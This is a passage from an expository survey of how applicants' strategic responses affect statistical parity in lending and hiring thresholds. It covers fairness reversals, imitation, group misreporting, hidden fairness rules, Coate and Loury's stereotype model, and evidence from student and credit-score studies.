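In simulations on seven datasets, rejected people succeeded more often by copying accepted applicants than by responding on their own. Classifiers designed for independent responses typically lost 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy when people copied each other. On simulated payment data, a classifier trained to account for copying was 86% accurate, compared with 76% for a standard strategic classifier. The copying was simulated, not observed, but people probably do learn from successful applicants they know. If they mostly know members of their own group, a group with few accepted members will have fewer examples to follow. The distance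 to the threshold does not capture this disadvantage.

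## Whether parity survives once people respond

A lender that calculates its parity thresholds from existing scores can be sure of equal selection rates only if applicants don't change those scores. Once the lender announces the thresholds, applicants who fall short will raise their scores to their group's threshold if acceptance is worth the effort. Parity then survives only if the same share of each group either already meets its threshold or finds it worth the effort to reach it.

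In the normal example with a standard deviation of 15 for group 0 and 10 for group 1, thresholds of 57.9 and 65.2 accept 30% of each group. If people are willing to raise their scores by up to 5 points, the same thresholds accept the 42% of group 0 who start at 52.9 or above and the 49% of group 1 who start at 60.2 or above. The response has the same effect as lowering both thresholds by 5 points. Estornell and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for any threshold when longer moves are harder to make. Group 1 gains more because its scores are packed more tightly.

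| Points people are willing to move | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 42% | 49% |
| 10 | 56% | 68% |
| 15 | 68% | 84% |
| 20 | 79% | 93% |
| 30 | 93% | 99% |

The gap grows to about 15 percentage points and then shrinks as almost everyone in both groups gets in. Parity also fails with the uniform scores, which run from 20 to 80 in group 0 and from 50 to 90 in group 1. A reach of 5 points raises the acceptance rate from 30% in both groups to 38.3% in group 0 and 42.5% in group 1.

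If the groups' score distributions differ only by a shift and each point is equally hard to gain in both groups, parity holds however far people are willing to move. Suppose group 0's scores are d points lower throughout, so that F0(x) = F1(x + d) and the parity thresholds satisfy t0 = t1 − d. After everyone within r points below their group's threshold has moved up to it, the lender rejects a share F0(t0 − r) of group 0, which equals F1(t1 − r), the share it rejects in group 1.

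Unequal effort per point breaks parity even when the standard deviations are equal. If both standard deviations are 10 but each point takes 1.5 times as much effort for group 0, that group's reach is 3.3 points instead of 5, and the acceptance rates are again 42% and 49%. With normal scores, a group's acceptance rate after people respond depends on its reach divided by its standard deviation. Reach is inversely proportional to effort per point, so the rate depends on effort per point multiplied by the standard deviation. That product also determines the group's burden under parity, so parity survives exactly when it also equalizes the burdens. Otherwise, the group with the larger burden ends up with the lower acceptance rate.

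In the 2003 credit score data, the departure from parity would be in the other direction. The parity thresholds, 58 for white borrowers and 20 for Black borrowers, accept 47% of each group. If borrowers could raise their scores by up to 5 points, acceptance would rise to about 52% for white borrowers and 58% for Black borrowers. The increase would be larger for Black borrowers because their scores are more concentrated around their threshold.

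### Parity on the scores the lender will receive

A lender that anticipates the response can aim for parity after people respond. It finds the thresholds that would accept the share it wants if nobody moved, then adds each group's reach to that group's threshold. In the example with standard deviations of 15 and 10, the thresholds become 62.9 and 70.2. The lender then accepts only people who start at or above 57.9 in the first group and 65.2 in the second, the same 30% of each group that it would accept without gaming.

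As in Braverman and Garg's example, some accepted applicants now get in only by changing their features. They make up about half of those accepted in group 1 and a third in group 0. The burden rises from 7.1 to 11.0 points in group 1 and from 10.7 to 14.5 in group 0.

The lender also has to know how much people are willing to raise their scores. If it allows for 5 points and they are willing to move 10, the selection rates are again 42% and 49%. It also can't simply adjust the thresholds to the scores it receives. With a threshold of 65.2, 19% of group 1 would submit a score of exactly 65.2. A very slightly higher threshold would seem to bring the selection rate back to 30%, but nearly all of these people would raise their scores to meet it.

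*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* finds in its experiments that a firm that anticipates gaming sets higher thresholds for both groups than a firm that does not, with or without a fairness constraint. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) defines fairness using each group's error rate after people have changed their features in response to the classifier, and looks for the classifier that minimizes the highest group error rate.

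### When the fairer rule ends up less fair

If a lender has to use one threshold for both groups and narrows the gap in selection rates by raising it, applicants' responses can bring the gap back.

The main example has means of 50 and 60 and standard deviations of 10. Suppose an unconstrained lender uses a threshold of 60, while a lender that gives some weight to parity uses 70. The table shows the gap in selection rates in percentage points.

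| Points people are willing to move | Gap with a threshold of 60 | Gap with a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 | 34 | 34 |
| 15 | 24 | 38 |
| 20 | 14 | 34 |

If people are willing to move more than 10 points, the rule meant to be fairer has the larger gap. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, call this a fairness reversal. In their model, the fair classifier maximizes a weighted combination of accuracy and equality between the groups, and people can spend up to a fixed budget on changing their features. Whenever the fair threshold is higher than the most accurate one, a reversal occurs at some budget. They also prove that a reversal occurs only if the fair threshold is higher, assuming that the error rate has a single low point and the gap has a single peak as the threshold rises.

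A more lenient fair rule does not have this problem. If the unconstrained lender uses a threshold of 50 and the fair lender uses 40, any response by applicants moves both lenders closer to accepting everyone, and the fair lender remains the closer of the two.

The fair rule tends to be stricter when the most accurate threshold is above the point where the gap peaks. Group 1 is then over-represented among people who only just qualify, so a higher threshold narrows the gap by excluding them. But these people are also closest to the new threshold and the first to requalify. With several features, the fair rule is stricter only if the weight on fairness is relatively small. The lenders most at risk are therefore those that want a moderate improvement in fairness with little loss of accuracy.

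Gaming can also reverse which rule is more accurate. It can only turn rejections into acceptances, so a stricter rule is better protected against it. At some budgets the fair rule becomes the more accurate one, though not necessarily at the budgets where it becomes less fair.

With separate thresholds, the comparison of strictness no longer applies, because parity lowers group 0's threshold and raises group 1's. Compared with a single threshold that accepts the same share overall, this reduces group 1's lead however far people move, as long as both groups are willing to move equally far. Parity can then produce the larger gap only by putting group 0 further ahead than group 1 would be under the single threshold. For example, if group 0's standard deviation is 5 and people are willing to move 15 points, the parity thresholds end up accepting 99% of group 0 and 84% of group 1, while a single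 threshold that originally accepted 30% of all applicants ends up accepting 90% and 95%.

In their 2021 paper, Estornell and colleagues tested classifiers on standard datasets by calculating people's best responses to them. Reversals were common in the data on law students and on crime in American communities, whatever the fairness criterion, classifier or training method. They were rare in the reoffending data when the classifier used several features, partly because the most predictive features in that data are less closely tied to race.

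The 2023 paper covers five datasets, and reversals are again common but not universal. Three of its examples, each with two features, show the difference between stricter and more lenient rules. The figures are the shares that the classifiers selected before anyone responded.

| What the classifier predicts | Unconstrained | Constrained to be fairer |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Men 63%, women 45% | Men 42%, women 39% |
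| Low crime in a community | White 84%, non-white 26% | White 62%, non-white 23% |
| Passing the bar exam | White 64%, non-white 35% | White 62%, non-white 51% |

The constrained income classifier narrowed the gap by selecting fewer people from both groups, and became less fair than the unconstrained one at some budgets. On the bar exam data, the constrained classifier mainly selected more non-white students and remained fairer over a broad range of budgets. These experiments show that such reversals are possible with realistic feature distributions, but not how often real applicants have a budget in the range where a reversal occurs.

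### Imitating qualified people

In the models so far, manipulation costs less for a person close to the threshold than for a person far below it. Zhang and colleagues study manipulation with a fixed cost, such as paying someone else to sit an exam or using a stolen identity to get a loan. An unqualified person who manipulates receives a random score from the distribution for qualified people, so qualified people gain nothing by manipulating. The lender uses a separate threshold for each group.

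The benefit of imitation is the increase in the chance of acceptance. At a threshold θ it is

Δ(θ) = U(θ) − Q(θ),

where U and Q are again the shares of unqualified and qualified people who score below θ. An unqualified person imitates if the cost is at most Δ(θ). If the threshold is very low, unqualified people get in anyway, and if it is very high, even a qualified person's score probably isn't enough. The share who imitate therefore peaks at a threshold in between, where qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to have that score.

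In the example where 70% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, scores average 60 for qualified people and 40 for unqualified ones, so the peak is at 50. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender ignores gaming when it sets its thresholds.

| Rule | Thresholds, groups 1 and 0 | Unqualified people who imitate, groups 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 45.8 and 54.2 | 64% and 64% |
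| Gap of at most 20 points, groups of equal size | 51.5 and 48.5 | 68% and 68% |
| Parity, groups of equal size | 55.1 and 44.9 | 62% and 62% |
| Parity, group 1 is 80% of the population | 48.1 and 38.7 | 67% and 43% |

Partial parity brings both thresholds close to 50 and increases gaming in both groups. Full parity moves them past 50 and slightly reduces gaming. When group 0 is small, its threshold moves far past the peak in gaming, while group 1's threshold only moves towards it, so gaming falls in group 0 and rises in group 1.

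Zhang and colleagues prove that all these combinations can also occur when the lender anticipates gaming. Their conditions depend on whether the lender would make a profit or a loss by accepting everyone in a group:

- Parity increases gaming in one group and reduces it in the other if the first group is profitable overall, very well qualified and a large enough part of the population, while the second is unprofitable. The effects can also be opposite when both groups are profitable or both are unprofitable, if one of them is far enough from breaking even.
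- Parity can increase gaming in both groups if both are profitable or both are unprofitable, and the lender's losses from gaming rise so steeply that its profit from at least one group has more than one local peak.
- Parity reduces gaming in both groups if both are profitable or both are unprofitable, and one group is large and close to breaking even. This also requires a condition on how the groups' score distributions compare.

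These results all measure parity on the scores before manipulation, so they do not imply equal selection rates afterwards. With groups of equal size, the parity thresholds in the table accept half of each group if nobody imitates. After imitation, they accept 62% of group 1 and 77% of group 0. Group 0 gains more because it has more unqualified members, and only unqualified members have a reason to imitate.

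A lender that anticipates imitation moves each group's threshold away from the peak, raising it for an unprofitable group and lowering it for a profitable one. If the effort of manipulation depended on the number of points gained, the lender would always raise its thresholds. Moving thresholds away from the peak widens the gap in selection rates if the unprofitable group already has the lower rate. When both groups are unprofitable, the gap can shrink or even reverse, because easy manipulation in the advantaged group leads the lender to raise that group's threshold.

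Zhang and colleagues illustrated these effects with the 2003 credit scores. They had no data on manipulation costs, so they assumed an average of 83% of the value of acceptance. In one variant, the average for Black borrowers was 63%. The table shows how many percentage points each group's selection rate, based on the original scores, is above that of Black borrowers when the lender has no fairness constraint.

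| Group | Lender ignores gaming | Lender anticipates gaming | Same, with lower costs for Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45 | 61 | 68 |
| Hispanic | 24 | 42 | 49 |
| Asian | 52 | 63 | 70 |

In this model, guarding against gaming therefore hurts Black borrowers even if they never cheat, and hurts them more if their cost of cheating is lower. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap with white borrowers rises from 45 to 79 points.

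When the researchers added parity, gaming generally rose in one group and fell in the other. When one group's manipulation costs were much lower, that group usually gamed more. When these costs were very high for everyone, parity increased gaming among both Black and Hispanic borrowers. For white and Asian borrowers, parity and equal opportunity sometimes had opposite effects. A regulator therefore can't tell whether parity will encourage or discourage gaming without knowing the manipulation costs, which are the part of the model not based on data.

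In the model, a lender that ignores gaming can earn more from both groups with a fairness constraint than without one, because the constraint may happen to move its thresholds away from the peak. In the credit data, this occurred under equal opportunity for white and Asian borrowers, but the gains were small.

### Claiming to belong to the other group

Separate thresholds give people another way to game the rule, by claiming to belong to the group with the lower threshold. In the main example, the parity thresholds are 55.2 for group 0 and 65.2 for group 1. The 38% of group 1 who score between them could be accepted by saying they belong to group 0. If they all did, the lender would in effect be using a single threshold of 55.2, which accepts 68% of group 1 and 30% of group 0.

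Estornell and colleagues' 2021 paper assumes that nobody can lie about their group. The 2023 paper treats group membership as one more feature that people can misreport and tests the effect. Reversals were even larger with a method that adjusts its decisions by group to equalize false positive rates than with classifiers that did not use the group. Fairness changed sharply at the exact budget at which people could first misreport their group.

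Real misreporting may be much less common than these calculations allow. Cassan (2015), in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, studied the Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1901, under which the colonial government of India gave members of "agricultural castes" certain advantages, including access to land that it distributed. Using the censuses from 1881 to 1921, Cassan estimates that 7.5% of the people who had an incentive to change their recorded caste did so within 20 years and that, as a result, 3.9% to 8.2% of the distributed land went to people outside the intended group.

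If 7.5% of the people with an incentive in the main example made a false claim, group 1's selection rate would rise from 30% to about 33%, so parity would fail, but only by a small margin. The comparison is rough, because changing one's caste in colonial Punjab was probably much harder than ticking a different box on a loan application, though a lender can ask for proof. The Punjab case suggests that even official records are not a complete safeguard, since the false identities appeared in the census.

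### Hiding the fairness rule

A lender could also try to prevent gaming by not telling applicants that the thresholds differ. In the main example, suppose people believe a single threshold of 60.9 applies to everyone and are willing to raise their scores by up to 5 points. The lender actually uses 55.2 for one group and 65.2 for the other. Nobody who starts below their real threshold reaches it, so the lender accepts exactly 30% of each group, compared with 49% of each if it had published the thresholds.

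Applicants still try to raise their scores, but all of that effort is wasted. About 14% of group 0 raise their scores to 60.9 although the lender would have accepted them anyway. About 20% of group 1 do the same but still score too low to be accepted. The secrecy at least protects the lender if the effort would only have been manipulation, but it also discourages useful effort if applicants could have become better qualified.

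In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this as a dilemma. They argue that publishing the fairness rule invites fairness reversal, while hiding it reduces social welfare, which they define as the number of qualified people the lender accepts after everyone has responded. They also argue that hiding the rule makes both groups spend more, because people first aim for the wrong threshold and then have to correct their scores.

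The theory behind the second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. If both groups' thresholds were equal to the one applicants expect, hiding the rule would change nothing, yet welfare would still be halved according to the formula in the proof. The argument about effort doesn't hold for group 1 when every point takes the same effort, since going from 58 to 60.9 and then to 65.2 takes no more effort than going straight from 58 to 65.2. The first half of the dilemma doesn't always hold either. Estornell and colleagues' theorems concern a fair rule that is stricter than the unconstrained one. With separate thresholds, parity can survive full disclosure, as it does when the groups differ only by a shift.

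Lv and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lender publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using, such as parity, equalized odds or no constraint, but not which one it has chosen. Applicants start with equal confidence in each. They apply repeatedly, and after each decision they use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rules that best predicted it. As long as the rules produce distinguishable decisions, applicants eventually identify the one in use.

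The researchers simulated this with up to 40 rounds of applications on four datasets: credit card default, income, diabetes and artificial payment data. Partial disclosure produced a smaller gap in selection rates than full disclosure on all four. Welfare was generally as high or higher under partial disclosure, especially in later rounds.

However, the benefit for fairness may be mostly temporary. In a test of different learning speeds, the gap for the slowest learners rose from 17.0 percentage points after 5 rounds to 18.8 after 40, and for the fastest from 18.2 to 19.6. Welfare also rose, as expected if people were aiming more accurately. Once applicants have worked out the rule, they know as much as if the lender had published it, so the gap seems unlikely to stay smaller in the long run. Few people apply for the same loan 40 times, but they can learn from other applicants or paid advisers,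 and those with access to either will learn the rule first.

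## Lower thresholds and the incentive to become qualified

Critics of parity object that lowering group 0's threshold gives its members less reason to become qualified. Defenders reply that a threshold far out of reach gives people no reason to try. Either can be right, because the incentive to qualify is weak when the threshold is very low or very high.

Suppose people decide whether to become qualified before they know their score. Qualifying raises their chance of acceptance by U(t) − Q(t), where U(t) and Q(t) are again the shares of unqualified and qualified people who score below the threshold t. The same difference earlier measured the benefit of imitating a qualified person. If scores average 60 for qualified people and 40 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 10, the chances are:

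| Threshold | Chance of acceptance if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Gain from qualifying, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 |
| 40 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 50 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| 60 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 70 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 |

Lowering a threshold from 70 to 50 more than quadruples the incentive to become qualified, but lowering it further to 30 removes that gain. In the earlier example, where 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 are qualified, parity hardly changes group 0's incentive if the groups are equally large, but cuts it by about a third if group 0 is only a fifth of the population.

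### Beliefs that confirm themselves

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) contains the best-known version of the objection. It models employers who assign workers to a good job or an ordinary one. Workers can become qualified for the good job at a cost, and the costs have the same distribution in both groups. Employers see each worker's group and a test score, but not whether the worker is qualified.

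An employer who believes that a share π of a group is qualified sets a threshold t(π) for that group, which is lower the larger π is. Workers who expect this threshold become qualified if their cost is at most w[U(t) − Q(t)], where w is the value of the good job. If G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c, the employer's belief turns out to be correct when

π = G(w[U(t(π)) − Q(t(π))]).

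This equation can have several solutions. Employers may then correctly believe that workers in one group are qualified more often than workers in the other, even though the groups started out identical. No single employer can change this outcome, because workers decide whether to become qualified before they know which employer they will meet.

Coate and Loury's simplest example uses a test with three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose 70% of qualified workers pass and 30% get an unclear result, while 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. The good job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Placing an unqualified worker in the good job loses three times as much as placing a qualified one earns, so employers want at least a 75% chance that the worker is qualified.

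Employers accept group 1 workers with unclear results but require a pass from group 0. The first two columns of the table show the outcome. Among workers with unclear results, 79% are qualified in group 1 and 72% in group 0, so treating the groups differently is profitable.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 before parity | Group 0 under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good job if qualified | 100% | 70% | 100% |
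| Chance if unqualified | 20% | 0% | 69% |
| Share who become qualified | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Share who get the good job | 78% | 44% | 78% |

Now the government requires employers to give the good job to the same share of each group. If group 0 is only 5% of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep the standard for group 1 unchanged and accept more of group 0. Employers accept everyone in group 0 with an unclear result and, at first, about a quarter of those who fail.

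Failing therefore matters less, and the share of group 0 that qualifies drops from 63% to 54%. With fewer qualified workers, employers have to accept more who fail, which weakens the incentive again. The share falls to 44%, then 36%, and settles at 28%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The selection rates are equal, but employers correctly believe that a smaller share of group 0 is qualified than before. If the government dropped the rule, employers would go back to requiring a pass, and group 0 would lose its gains.

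This outcome requires group 0 to be small. If group 0 made up more than about 5.6% of the workforce in this example, employers would prefer to comply at least partly by rejecting some members of group 1. The general theorem also requires group 1 to be a large enough share of the workforce, though how large depends on the other parameters.

### When parity removes the stereotype

A rule that made employers treat equal test results equally would end the stereotype in this model, because both groups would then have the same reason to qualify. Coate and Loury set this solution aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees; selection rates are much easier to check.

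Equal selection rates can also end the stereotype. Raising a threshold excludes some people directly, but it can also lead more people to become qualified, which increases the number selected. If the direct exclusion always has the larger effect on a group's selection rate, each selection rate corresponds to only one threshold. Employers must then use the same threshold for both groups to satisfy parity, so the same share of each group becomes qualified.

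The normal scores in the first table show both possibilities. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If acceptance is worth 1, the selection rate falls steadily as the threshold rises, from 73% at a threshold of 40 to 62% at 50, so parity removes any difference between the groups. If acceptance is worth 1.4, thresholds of 37 and 50 both give a selection rate of 81%, but only 52% of a group becomes qualified at the lower threshold, compared with 96% at the higher one. Employers can then satisfy parity while holding the groups to different standards.

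As a rule of thumb, Coate and Loury suggest that parity will remove stereotypes if the test is a weak indicator of who is qualified, or if the average worker would find qualifying a poor investment even with the strongest incentive. Neither condition is necessary, as the example with acceptance worth 1 shows. They also warn that equality can come from employers lowering their opinion of group 1.

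If qualifying is actually harder for group 0, parity can widen the difference in qualifications even without any stereotype. When both groups' thresholds are below the point where the incentive to qualify is strongest, modestly narrowing the gap in selection rates lowers group 0's threshold and raises group 1's, so fewer people qualify in group 0 and more in group 1. When both thresholds are above that point, the same policy narrows the gaps in both selection rates and qualifications.

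Coate and Loury generally prefer a bonus paid to members of the disadvantaged group (group 0) who get the good job, because it raises the reward for qualifying at every threshold. A large payment to employers for hiring from group 0 can have the same drawback as parity, since it encourages them to lower the threshold. But in the extreme case of the defenders' argument, where employers accept no one from group 0, the bonus gives no one a reason to qualify, and parity seems to be the only one of these policies that could help.

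### Groups with different scores or costs

Coate and Loury assume that qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption, so its model is closer to cases where the score understates one group's qualifications.

In one version of their model, a person in group 0 is qualified if they score above 50, while a person in group 1 is qualified only above 70. Suppose the groups are equally large, acceptance is worth 0.5, costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and accepting a qualified person earns as much as accepting an unqualified one loses. Three pairs of thresholds then give these results:

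| Thresholds, groups 0 and 1 | Share of group 0 that becomes qualified | Share of group 1 that becomes qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 36% |
| 70 and 70 | 30% | 50% |
| 50 and 70 | 50% | 50% |

If the institution must use a single threshold, it can settle at either 50 or 70, depending on where it starts. A threshold of about 58 would lead 42% of each group to qualify, but any small disturbance would push the institution away from it. Separate thresholds sort everyone correctly and satisfy parity, since the institution accepts half of each group.

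The lower threshold gives group 0 a stronger incentive to become qualified than a single threshold of 70 does. A threshold of 70 rejects two-fifths of the qualified people in group 0, so qualifying is worth less to them. The objection to lower thresholds is therefore wrong when they only correct an error in the score.

The result is less clear when no threshold can separate qualified from unqualified people. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with the 2003 credit scores and let the lender choose the most profitable threshold for each group, without requiring parity. When costs were evenly spread, fewer Black and Hispanic people became qualified than under a single rule, and more white and Asian people did, although the differences were under three percentage points. With other cost distributions, separate thresholds could greatly reduce one group's qualification rate, depending on the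 initial rate. A lender that seeks only profit may respond to a low rate with a strict threshold, which keeps the rate low.

Liu and colleagues also find that if qualifying costs one group much more, the only lasting outcome may be a rule that suits the other group. Subsidizing qualification can then help the disadvantaged group, unlike the subsidies for manipulation that Hu and colleagues studied. In the credit simulation, lower costs for Black borrowers generally raised the share who became qualified, though very large subsidies made the outcome cycle instead of settling.

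### Cheap manipulation or costly improvement

People who want a higher score can often choose between manipulation and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* assumes that manipulation costs less, while improvement tends to raise the score more and makes the person qualified. Both actions have a fixed cost and an uncertain effect on the score. People choose the action that most increases their chance of acceptance after subtracting its cost, or do nothing if neither increase exceeds its cost.

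If improvement is feasible, people's choices depend on how far below the threshold they are. People just below it manipulate, because a small increase is probably enough. People further down improve, because manipulation probably wouldn't get them to the threshold, and people very far down do nothing.

Parity raises group 1's threshold, which leaves more of its members too far below the threshold for manipulation to work. Under the paper's assumptions, more people in group 1 therefore improve. Parity also lowers group 0's threshold, so fewer of its members improve and more of its unqualified members manipulate. As in Coate and Loury's model, this applies only below the threshold at which improvement peaks. If group 0's threshold starts far above that point, lowering it leads more people to improve.

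The paper tests these results on simulated applicants drawn from the 2003 credit scores. Its assumptions about manipulation and improvement are as follows, with acceptance worth 1:

| | Manipulation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gain for unqualified people, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 7 to 45 | 45 to 85 |
| Gain for qualified people, on the same scale | 7 to 45 | 57 to 97 |
| Average gains in the sources the paper cites, in credit-score points | 7 to 45 | 45 to 85 |

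Manipulation here includes paying to be added to someone else's credit account (renting a "tradeline"). Improvement includes repaying on time and taking out a small loan designed to build a credit record.

A lender that ignores these responses sets a much lower threshold for African American applicants under parity than it would without a fairness rule. Many are accepted without doing anything, others manipulate, and fewer become qualified. A lender that anticipates the responses lowers the threshold only modestly, because it expects some applicants to improve enough to be accepted. More people in both groups end up qualified than when the lender ignores their responses, and the lender loses less profit.

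The gains assumed in the simulation are much too large, which weakens this evidence. A gain of 45 to 85 credit-score points is only about 8% to 15% of the full scale, but the simulation uses 45% to 85%. With these figures, improvement is worthwhile for an unqualified person as far as 71 points below the threshold on the 100-point scale. A lender that anticipates responses sets thresholds of roughly 50 to 60, so even someone with a score of zero has a reason to improve, and lowering the threshold can only reduce improvement. The experiment therefore leaves out people for whom acceptance is out of reach, who are the people the defenders' argument depends on.

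A higher threshold does not always favour improvement over manipulation, either. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) model a setting where improvement can fail and manipulation can be detected. Every unqualified person does one or the other before knowing their score. If the chance that improvement succeeds and the chance that the lender detects manipulation add up to at least 100% (for instance, 70% and 40%), a higher threshold always leads more people to manipulate. At a very high threshold hardly anyone gets a loan, so improvement loses its advantage and more people choose manipulation, which is easier. A lower threshold would then shift people towards improvement.

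### Thresholds that are out of reach

The credit data suggest that many more people may be unable to reach the threshold than in the simulation. Suppose borrowers can raise their scores by up to 10 points on the 100-point scale, which is closer to the gains the paper cites. By interpolation from the Federal Reserve Board's figures, only about 5% of Black borrowers are within 10 points of a single threshold of 58, compared with about 23% for the threshold of 20 under parity.

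The borrowers who score between 48 and 58 lose their reason to make an effort, because the lender now accepts them as they are. But more than four times as many people gain such a reason, which may lead them either to improve or to manipulate.

*Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020) makes a similar argument about competitions. In its model, people differ in how hard they find it to learn, and they compete for a fixed set of places or jobs that vary in value. Stronger competitors discourage people who are already behind, but make the leaders work harder.

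A representative quota reserves prizes for the disadvantaged group in proportion to its size, which is equivalent to statistical parity. Members of the group then compete only with each other. The model predicts that most of them will learn more, while a small number at the top will learn less because they face weaker competition. The effects on the other group are the opposite, and its average learning could rise or fall.

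Cotton and colleagues attribute the difference from Coate and Loury partly to the scarcity of good places. In Coate and Loury's model, employers can give the good job to as many workers as they like, so one worker's success doesn't reduce another's chances. With a fixed number of places, the effective threshold depends on how well everyone else does. The fixed-number assumption fits university admissions better than lending, where the number of loans can usually grow.

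### Evidence from students

Cotton, Hickman and Price tested their prediction with pupils in the fifth to eighth grades of American schools. They paid large groups of pupils prizes of different sizes according to their relative performance in a mathematics exam. Pupils from two adjacent grades took part together, and the younger ones, who had studied mathematics for one year less, served as the disadvantaged group.

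The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two versions of the competition. In one, both grades competed for the same prizes, and in the other, a proportional share of the prizes was reserved for the younger grade. They also tracked how much the pupils studied on a mathematics website before the exam.

*Affirmative action and human capital investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2022) reports that the quota increased both study effort and exam performance for most of the disadvantaged pupils. The most able pupils in that group performed worse, but the group's average rose. This is good evidence that a target within reach can motivate people more than a distant one, because random assignment meant that keener pupils could not choose the quota.

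In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied the effects of a Supreme Court ruling that allowed universities in three American states to resume affirmative action. Using national SAT data, they found positive effects for both white students and under-represented minorities. In Texas school records, they found that racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

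The improvements among minority students were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the reward for studying. This fits the argument about reach, since easier admission to a selective university matters little to a pupil who would still be far from getting in. In the mathematics competition, by contrast, prizes of different sizes could give pupils at many levels something to aim for. A lender's yes-or-no decision is more like selective university admission, so lowering the threshold will mainly affect people near the new one.

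Evidence from Brazil does not support the objection either. Akhtari and colleagues cite a study by Estevan, Gall and Morin (2019) of affirmative action at a large Brazilian university. Its title, *Redistribution Without Distortion*, summarizes its finding.

None of these studies of students tests the part of Coate and Loury's model in which employers form beliefs about a group. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) come closer in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*. They created a simple laboratory labour market in which firms came to discriminate against one group of workers, then subsidised firms for hiring from that group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect, and practically eliminated discrimination while they were in place. However, the experiment tested subsidies rather than a requirement of equal selection rates.

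The student evidence therefore counts against the claim that lower thresholds generally discourage effort, but it does not rule out a patronizing equilibrium where a small group faces a very low threshold. It is also weak evidence about manipulation, because studying more mathematics improves pupils' knowledge of it, whereas renting a tradeline does not make a borrower any more likely to repay. A threshold that comes within reach could encourage either real improvement or manipulation, since the same reasoning about distance applies to both.

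A lender could distinguish improvement from manipulation by tracking repayment among borrowers who raise their scores to meet the new threshold. If they repay as often as other borrowers in their group who already had that score, they probably became more creditworthy. If they repay no more often than people who stayed at the lower score, they probably manipulated their scores.
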